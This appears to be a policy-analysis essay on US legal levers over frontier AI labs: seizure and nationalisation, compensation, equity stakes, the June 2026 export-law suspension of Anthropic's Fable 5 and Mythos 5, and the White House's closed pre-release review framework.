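The act helps officials most when they want access to what a company already makes, and least when they want to change what it builds.

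### Seizing a company

In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's will, a test that courts still use.

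Title II of the DPA gave Truman a lawful way to take property, but his lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, so a president who seized a lab today would be acting without that power.

An older clause of the Military Selective Service Act, still in force, lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain defence orders. But it applies to "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for the armed forces' exclusive use, and a general-purpose model on rented servers does not easily fit these terms.

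Congress could pass a new law. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems right for a phrase in a draft.

Even if a statute authorizes a takeover, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", usually market value, for private property it takes. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so the rule would probably cover a model's weights (its trained parameters) and the methods behind them, as well as buildings and chips. A temporary takeover can require compensation too. In 1951 the Court made the government pay for losses at a coal mine it had run during a wartime strike.

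Funding rounds give a rough idea of the price of a lab. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $380 billion | $852 billion | $1.23 trillion |
| Half the shares | $190 billion | $426 billion | $616 billion |
| A tenth of the shares | $38 billion | $85 billion | $123 billion |

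The two companies' combined valuation is nearly seven times what the White House requested for all federal research and development in fiscal 2026. These valuations are more than eight months old, which is a long time in this industry, and a court might well choose different ones. Google DeepMind has no separate market price because it belongs to Alphabet. The government would not necessarily pay less if it frightened investors first, because courts try to ignore changes in value caused by the taking itself. But the government can often take property first and pay after the owner sues, so the price would not prevent a seizure in an emergency.

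Taking a copy of one model would cost much less. A court might set compensation at a few billion dollars based on what Anthropic spends on training, though the company would also demand payment for lost sales. jhallard estimates that the copy would fall behind the best closed models within a quarter.

### Would a seized lab still work?

Even if Congress passed the law and provided the money, the lab's staff could resign the next day. The Defense Production Act's priority power excludes employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour.

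Many of the most important researchers are already rich, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. Much of what they know is also hard to write down, such as which experiments to trust or how to fix a disappointing training run. For these reasons, jhallard thinks coercion would be self-defeating. In jhallard's scenario, the government forces a lab to remove a model's refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, and several senior safety researchers leave. Investors become alarmed, and the government has to guarantee the lab's debts in return for board seats. Security clearances then divide the workforce and slow everyone down, until the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

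The scenario is invented, and there is little real evidence for it. jhallard cites Meta, which hired star researchers at enormous expense and by early 2026 had still not rejoined the leading labs. This suggests that money cannot quickly assemble a good team, but a nationalised lab would already have a team and would have to keep it. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic isn't much of a test either, since it put the company and its staff on the same side against the government.

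The objection that researchers would leave a nationalised lab is weaker if the government takes over all the American labs at once, because those researchers would have fewer other places to work. How much the objection matters also depends on the purpose of the takeover. Losing the researchers would ruin a plan to build the best possible model, but if officials wanted to stop a dangerous project, a slowdown would be roughly what they intended, provided the same people didn't restart the work elsewhere.

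jhallard offers the most interesting reply to his own argument. The labs are trying to automate their research, and the more they succeed, the less they depend on people who can walk out. A lab with 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, while one with 15 executives overseeing automated research looks more like an ordinary defence contractor. The government could then simply wait. In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on models coming closer to improving themselves without human help, so this may not take long. jhallard allows that the last 50 or so people might remain impossible to replace, and that nobody inside the labs knows.

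### Control without ownership

Cheng and colleagues argued in 2024 that people debating a new Manhattan Project should instead expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control of frontier labs one lever at a time as national security worries grow, but leaves the companies in private hands. They listed thirteen groups of levers, including oversight of daily operations, limits on customers and uses, security rules for staff, control over computing power, and shareholdings. They saw full nationalization as a last resort because a lighter combination of levers would nearly always give officials what they wanted.

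The general prediction has held up well. By December 2026, Washington had threatened one company with the Defense Production Act and blacklisted it, used export law to take its models off the market, and arranged to examine new models before release, but it had not bought or seized a frontier lab. Events also moved faster than in the paper's illustrative scenario, in which mild government control began in 2027.

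The Cairo Review expects the government to start with reporting and testing to gain visibility, then set conditions on release, and later move to classified work and government priority over computing power. Washington skipped steps. It forced models off the market in June while testing was still voluntary, and it had dropped Biden's mandatory reporting the year before. The government seems to be reacting to each alarm more than steadily tightening control.

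Cheng and colleagues also expected the government to avoid harming American AI research unless it had an agreement with China. The government has not tried to pause training by law, which supports their view. Yet Hegseth's attempted boycott put one of the leading American labs at risk over two clauses in a contract. Cheng and colleagues assumed that officials would choose measures to fit a security goal, and gave less weight to the possibility that officials would act out of anger.

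A more basic problem is that the soft nationalisation thesis is hard to disprove, because almost any government action towards a lab can count as another lever. A better test is whether the levers give the government control when a company resists. Anthropic still had not accepted the Pentagon's terms months after the threat, so by that test soft nationalisation was incomplete. The Cairo Review describes it as "already underway" and argues that a crisis could push Washington further, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a dangerous training run that officials discovered too late.

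### Public shares

Buying shares is a less coercive way to gain influence, and the Trump administration has already used it in other industries. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly using grants it had awarded the company but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the deal gave it a financial interest but little formal control.

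The Intel method would be hard to repeat with a frontier lab, because the government has no large unpaid grants to convert into shares. A tenth of Anthropic at its February valuation would cost more than four times what the government paid for its Intel stake, and the $1 billion that Congress provided for the DPA in 2025 would buy about a quarter of one percent of the company. In exchange for shares, officials could instead offer help with chips, electricity, permits and access to foreign markets, which the Cairo Review notes the companies need.

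U.S. Steel is a better precedent for control. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought it in June 2025, the government received a "golden share" with vetoes over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. It got those vetoes because the deal needed clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, whose powers come from the part of the DPA that never expires. OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised money from Gulf state investors. Such investments might allow the government to ask for similar rights, though small passive ones often escape the committee's review.

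Trump and OpenAI have both shown support for public shares in AI companies. In early June 2026, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading labs, which the Cairo Review treats as an "apparent proposal". OpenAI had suggested a public wealth fund in April that would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI. The fund is mostly meant to spread the profits, which it can do without any say over what the companies build.

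Congress has been more cautious about government shareholding in general. In June a Senate defence panel proposed limits on the Pentagon's direct stakes in companies, along with an oversight board and briefings for Congress (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). The House bill to renew the DPA would also set conditions on equity investments.

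A stake could also weaken the government's other tools. An administration that holds $38 billion of Anthropic's shares loses money when it delays one of the company's models and gains when it delays a competitor's. A fund that owned part of every lab would remove the incentive to delay competitors, but it would still give the government a financial reason to want faster development.

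## Can export law stop a model's release?

On the evening of June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to take two Anthropic models off the market. Export law normally governs the shipment of goods and technical know-how to other countries, and the federal government had never used it to control access to an AI model. The action had a faster effect than any other federal action against a frontier developer, but its legal basis is doubtful and no court has ruled on it.

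### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a smaller group of customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards during weeks of testing before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the launch, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

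Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Officials feared that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards and that foreign military intelligence services could then use the model for cyberattacks.

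Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. A wilful breach of export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Both maximums are far higher than those under the Defense Production Act.

The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its customers were American, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. A developer that already checked its customers' nationality could have kept both models available to Americans.

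Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On June 14 more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Lutnick partly relented on June 26. His second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. It also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the model again. Anthropic said the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

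Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, since they could name every organisation with access to Mythos. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a wider shift from controlling weights and hardware toward deciding who may use a model and for what.

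On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both models, and Fable came back the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that in return Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The company also added a safeguard against the technique that had apparently alarmed officials. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

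### A letter that takes effect on arrival

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for exports it could previously make without one. These letters normally come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control agency. BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments, and the company must comply as soon as it receives the letter.

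BIS has sent such letters fairly often to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers, and public rules often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Nobody outside the government had seen one that applied to every foreign national.

When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application. BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal (D-WA) asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a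 phone call". He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of CAISI, Commerce's small testing office.

The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that major policy was increasingly being made through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

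### Two provisions that cover for each other

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach or support the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

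Section 4817 contains no such list of countries, so it is the better basis for a worldwide order. But it applies only to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. No public evidence shows that officials completed that process for Fable or Mythos. Kessler's testimony that no interagency review was needed is therefore more consistent with the regulation than with the statute.

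Section 744.22 needs no such process, and it applies to any item the regulations cover. Its weakness is that it is aimed at a list of countries. The government can argue that a Chinese intelligence officer could use an account opened in Canada, just as a smuggler can buy chips through a company in a friendly country. That would justify some controls outside the listed countries, but it is harder to see how it justifies a licence requirement for every foreign national, including a British engineer working at Anthropic's own office. Lutnick's letter also did not say which military intelligence uses he had in mind.

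The law firm Mayer Brown takes a similar view in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It thinks that the models' reported hacking abilities give the security finding "a factual basis in public record", but that a worldwide rule on these grounds has no precedent.

### Is a model "technology"?

Export law defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. The blueprints for a jet engine are one example. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter never identified the product for which Fable and Mythos were necessary. The regulations do list "models" as a form technology can take, but that wording dates to at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.

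*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control. The model's weights fit most easily into export law, since anyone with them and enough computing power can run a copy. A developer that sends those files abroad is transferring something in the ordinary sense. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so controlling them would not affect ordinary users.

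An export control on a model would affect some of Anthropic's staff. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt, but many researchers on work visas are not. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could lock out some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model, and that over time it would make foreign talent much harder to hire. A long-lasting order could therefore slow a lab's research, while losing three weeks' sales probably would not.

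Commerce could also try to control the model's answers. If Fable explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, that explanation might count as technology, and the user would clearly have received it. This theory is stronger than it first looks, but it supports blocking only particular answers. To justify banning the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

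### Is using a model an export?

That leaves access to the running model, which the June letter restricted. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as extending technology-transfer laws to the mere use of technology.

BIS had previously taken the opposite view. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that a customer who uses software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, has not received an export. Cloud companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. BIS can change its interpretation, but it had not warned the industry that it would.

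*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, applies the same reasoning to AI. A person who sends Fable a question gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or code. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. If using Fable is not a release, the deemed-export rule does not apply to foreign users in the United States.

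Commerce's best reply may be that a model's abilities can be copied by distillation, which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this to Claude. The Harvard essay compares distillation to working backwards from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, to the source code. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code.

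The comparison isn't perfect, since distillation may be a much more practical way to copy a model than reverse engineering is to copy a program. But distillation takes a huge number of queries, so the risk of it is a better argument for limiting bulk use than for stopping a foreign student from asking one question.

Some export lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is persuasive about the law's purpose, but a court would still have to find that a reply from a server in the United States fits the law's definition of an export.

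Another criticism seems weaker. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, but Anthropic's servers were a very good chokepoint. The company switched off a worldwide product within hours, which no chipmaker could do with chips it had already shipped. The argument applies much better to open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

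### What Congress seemed to think

In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to bring remote access under export law, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that existing law did not "explicitly" cover it.

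The bill had not become law when Lutnick acted. On June 25, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), by the advocacy group FDD Action, which supports the bill, still described remote access as a dangerous loophole, although Commerce had acted two weeks earlier as if the loophole did not exist.

Courts usually hesitate to infer much from a bill that has not become law, because Congress sometimes passes a law just to confirm a power that an agency already has. The House debate also focused mainly on Chinese companies renting American chips. Even so, the sponsors of a bill with such wide support believed Commerce lacked the power, which is awkward for the department.

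The bill would remove the biggest legal weakness of the June order by letting Commerce control remote use by a foreign person whenever the secretary found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. One cosponsor told the House that this meant people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the bill's definition does not list any countries.

In November, BIS wrote a public rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule avoids the theory in Lutnick's letter. It licenses the chip, which crosses a border, so BIS did not have to claim that using the chip remotely is an export.

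The same rule formally removed AI model weights from the list of controlled items, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. The Biden administration had added them in January 2025, and the Trump administration never enforced the control. BIS could still try to control unlisted weights with another is-informed letter.

### The customer who sued

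Anthropic complied and negotiated, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform around Fable 5, sued instead. The American company, which had employees in Canada, asked the federal district court in Washington on June 23 to throw out the order (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises the company's main argument, that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

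Legion had few other arguments because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary court review of agency action. Companies that sue other regulators often argue that officials reasoned badly or ignored evidence, but a challenger under this act generally has to show that officials clearly exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on whether remote use is an export. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Courts can sometimes hear a dispute after the government backs down, particularly if it might repeat the action, but someone has to keep funding the lawsuit.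 An order that lasts less than three weeks will often end before a court rules.

### Does blocking a release restrict speech?

Under the First Amendment, courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it is published. If a model or its answers count as speech, a rule that makes a developer wait for permission to release the model looks like a prior restraint.

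The closest earlier case also involved export law. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999, finding that the licensing rules gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. The court then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, the government loosened its rules, and the litigation ended without a binding precedent. The same objection applies to Lutnick's first letter, because it took effect "until further notice" and set no standard that Anthropic could meet to have the order lifted.

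But Bernstein wanted to publish his code for others to read, whereas Anthropic keeps its model secret and sells the answers. Users might have a stronger claim than the company. The Supreme Court held in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign political mail, and a similar right might cover a chatbot's answers.

The government would reply that it never barred Americans from using Fable, and that Anthropic chose to cut them off. Foreigners abroad would struggle to bring a claim, since the Supreme Court has said they have no First Amendment rights. Foreign nationals living in the United States probably have the strongest claim, because the order named them directly and the Constitution generally protects their speech.

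Legion made a related argument about "informational materials", such as books and films, which Congress has said presidents may not block with economic sanctions. According to the Harvard essay, Fable's answers arguably qualify. Lutnick relied on a different statute without that limit, although the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available. The essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption, but it seems a poor fit for a model whose weights nobody outside the company can download. Because the exemption seems to fit open-weight models much better, export law may be weakest against their release, which is also the hardest kind to undo.

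National security would weigh heavily in the government's favor. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, even though about 170 million Americans used it. But Congress had passed that law after long debate, and the Court found that it served a purpose unrelated to what people said on the app. The government could claim a similar purpose for the Fable order. It would have more trouble explaining why a concern about cybersecurity required it to stop every foreign user from asking about any subject.

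### Emergency or pressure on a critic?

The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. As Rozenshtein relates it, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law only after the company refused. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since it is a major investor in Anthropic as well as a supplier. Anthropic itself had also warned about its Mythos models' hacking abilities, so it is easy to understand why officials were alarmed.

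Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which found a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Rozenshtein says the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

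There were also reasons to suspect the government's motives. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found, on a record it called "slim", that the blacklisting was retaliation. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out.

Later events make a simple vendetta less likely. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. The known conditions for lifting the order concerned security, not the military restrictions that had caused the earlier dispute. Officials also withdrew the order fairly quickly, when they could have kept Anthropic waiting for months. The evidence that would settle the question has never become public, but most likely officials were genuinely worried, had little trust in the company,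 and took a drastic measure sooner than they would have with a firm they liked.

Whatever its motive, the order led Anthropic to withdraw a product it had just launched, add a safeguard, and promise to work with the government on unreleased models. That promise could matter most, since officials used a problem with one model to gain some influence over later ones. There is no sign that the order slowed Anthropic's research, though it kept the company's foreign staff from using its best models for two weeks.

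Repeating the order would have a downside for Washington too. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. A long ban would give foreign customers a good reason to choose a Chinese model, or any other that Washington could not cut off.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly alternative, in which BIS would publish technical thresholds under a temporary category for newly controlled items. Before releasing a model, every developer could then see what worried the government.

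No second export order against a model appears to have become public by early December 2026. Is-informed letters are private, but a shutdown on the scale of June's would be hard to hide. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned in his July testimony that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any lab that skips the voluntary review. Trump had set up that review ten days before the Anthropic order.

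## How voluntary is government review before release?

The leading labs let the government test their models long before anyone threatened them with export law. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave CAISI access to major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). CAISI had no power to delay a launch.

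Officials began asking for more than testing after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The White House asked the company to hold off on expanding access beyond the organisations it had first selected, although Trump had not yet signed any order on the subject.

By early May, White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for a formal review system. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them. Sources at the top companies told Axios that they were cooperating. This was more than a month before the export order against Anthropic, so fear of that order can't explain their cooperation.

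### An order that took two attempts

Trump first planned to sign an executive order on May 21 and invited the heads of five AI companies to the Oval Office to watch. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a few last-minute phone calls stopped the signing, even though the draft already disclaimed any mandatory authority.

The order he signed on June 2 was milder, letting the government examine a model for up to 30 days instead of the 90 in the draft. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Companies seem to have had a fair amount of influence over the terms of review.

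Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a test and a framework.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Any model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. CAISI has no named role, though the head of its parent agency is among those consulted on the design. On this wording, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the review.

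The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the model can stay with those partners before everyone else gets it, so a company could wait much longer than 30 days to release it publicly even if everyone followed the order's terms.

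The order's best-known clause provides that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause protects companies less than it appears to, because it limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company could not sue on the strength of the clause. Commerce issued its June 12 export order under export law, which the clause does not restrict, although the export order went against the spirit of the clause and the Center for American Progress calls it a "stark contradiction".

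The order does not specify what happens if reviewers find something alarming. It sets no passing standard and gives no official the power to postpone a release.

### A framework that companies could read but not copy

On August 3, a White House official said that the framework was complete and had met its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Gao (2026), a Chinese-language article in the business outlet Yicai. A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that attended have had to rely on memory.

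Accounts differ on how much the labs knew beforehand. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans who said the labs had not seen details before the meeting. Both could be true if the final text differed much from the draft.

Most public information about the contents comes from people who attended or heard about the August meetings and spoke to reporters. The main report is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4. The sources' description differs from the order in several ways.

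| | Executive Order 14409 | The framework, as sources described it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Excluded |
| Who is in charge | The NSA's director decides which models qualify | Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review |
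| Government access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | A 30-day review before release |
| Security | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Developers and officials choose them together | Names and criteria unknown |

According to these sources, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One of them told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean". That may work for OpenAI, which has no doubt that its best model is near the frontier, but a company slightly further back would have to guess or ask whether its model counts.

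Excluding open-weight models leaves a large gap. If the aim is to keep a dangerous tool from hostile hackers, a model that anyone can download is a more serious case than one on a company's own servers. The framework was "never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models, as Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), because it depends on cooperation from developers. That explains why Chinese developers are outside the framework, but not why an American company with an open model should be.

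Gao reports that the White House had put no single department or official in charge of the review, and that the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together.

### Why nobody has published it

The order classifies the benchmark. Publishing the test would show foreign intelligence services what the NSA worries about and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. The framework isn't classified, but when asked about it, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That is the closest the administration has come to explaining why it hasn't made the framework public. At the August meeting, officials also told companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold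 fuels industry concerns*.

Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House in September to release the text of the framework. Five Democratic senators had already written to ask what standards officials were using.

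On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the review. It sued on September 1, and its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that each time a model goes through the review, the government applies rules that nobody can examine in time. Two weeks later, the White House science office produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

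*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the framework was still unpublished on October 13, and it does not appear to have come out since.

### The GPT-5.6 launch

The release that looked most like licensing happened five weeks before the framework existed. On June 26, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The company wrote that it was doing so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Gao reports that officials also had to approve each customer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

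*AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, says the preview was meant to give the government time to assess what the model could do (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9.

The White House has said that it neither approves nor disapproves releases, which is legally accurate because no statute gives it that role. But OpenAI wanted to launch on June 26, held back when officials asked, and launched the day after they reportedly cleared it. If leverage is judged by whether a company changed course, this is one of the clearest cases in 2026. The main reason for caution is that the evidence for OpenAI's original plan is a statement Altman made on the day of the preview, and as chief executive he had an interest in blaming someone else for the delay.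 Still, he had little to gain from inventing a government request while his company needed the government's goodwill.

The public launch was delayed by 13 days. Some of OpenAI's paying customers had access to the model in the meantime, and there is no sign that the company's own researchers stopped using it.

How officials handled the autumn's releases, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, is less clear. No public order held any of them back. The government does not announce when a review starts or ends, so outsiders can't distinguish a model that passed quickly from one that waited a month unless the developer discloses it, as OpenAI did in June. By early September OpenAI had released a version of Astra, which would have been an obvious candidate if officials had wanted to stop a release, because it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's own highest level of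 cybersecurity risk.

That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to let Britain's AI Security Institute test their new models, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch in June. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The timing makes that a reasonable suspicion, but nobody outside the process can check it without the framework's text. If the framework does have that effect, Washington's review is depriving the labs of an experienced outside tester.

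### A licence in all but name?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the system is voluntary "in name only". He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but says three events together did: the Commerce Department took one company's models off the market, the next company to launch did what officials asked, and everybody then waited for the government to clear the release. In his view, officials now need only make requests because companies have seen the punishment.

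People with quite different politics doubt that the review is truly voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything Biden had tried. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described the arrangement to Yicai as a system of soft compliance. In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk.

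The strongest counterargument is that the companies were already cooperating. Two of them signed testing agreements in 2024, when nobody was threatening them, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative. According to Gao, Anthropic also supports mandatory testing and would let the government block a high-risk model, while Google has proposed an independent body to check voluntary safety audits. A company with these views might well submit its model for review without pressure.

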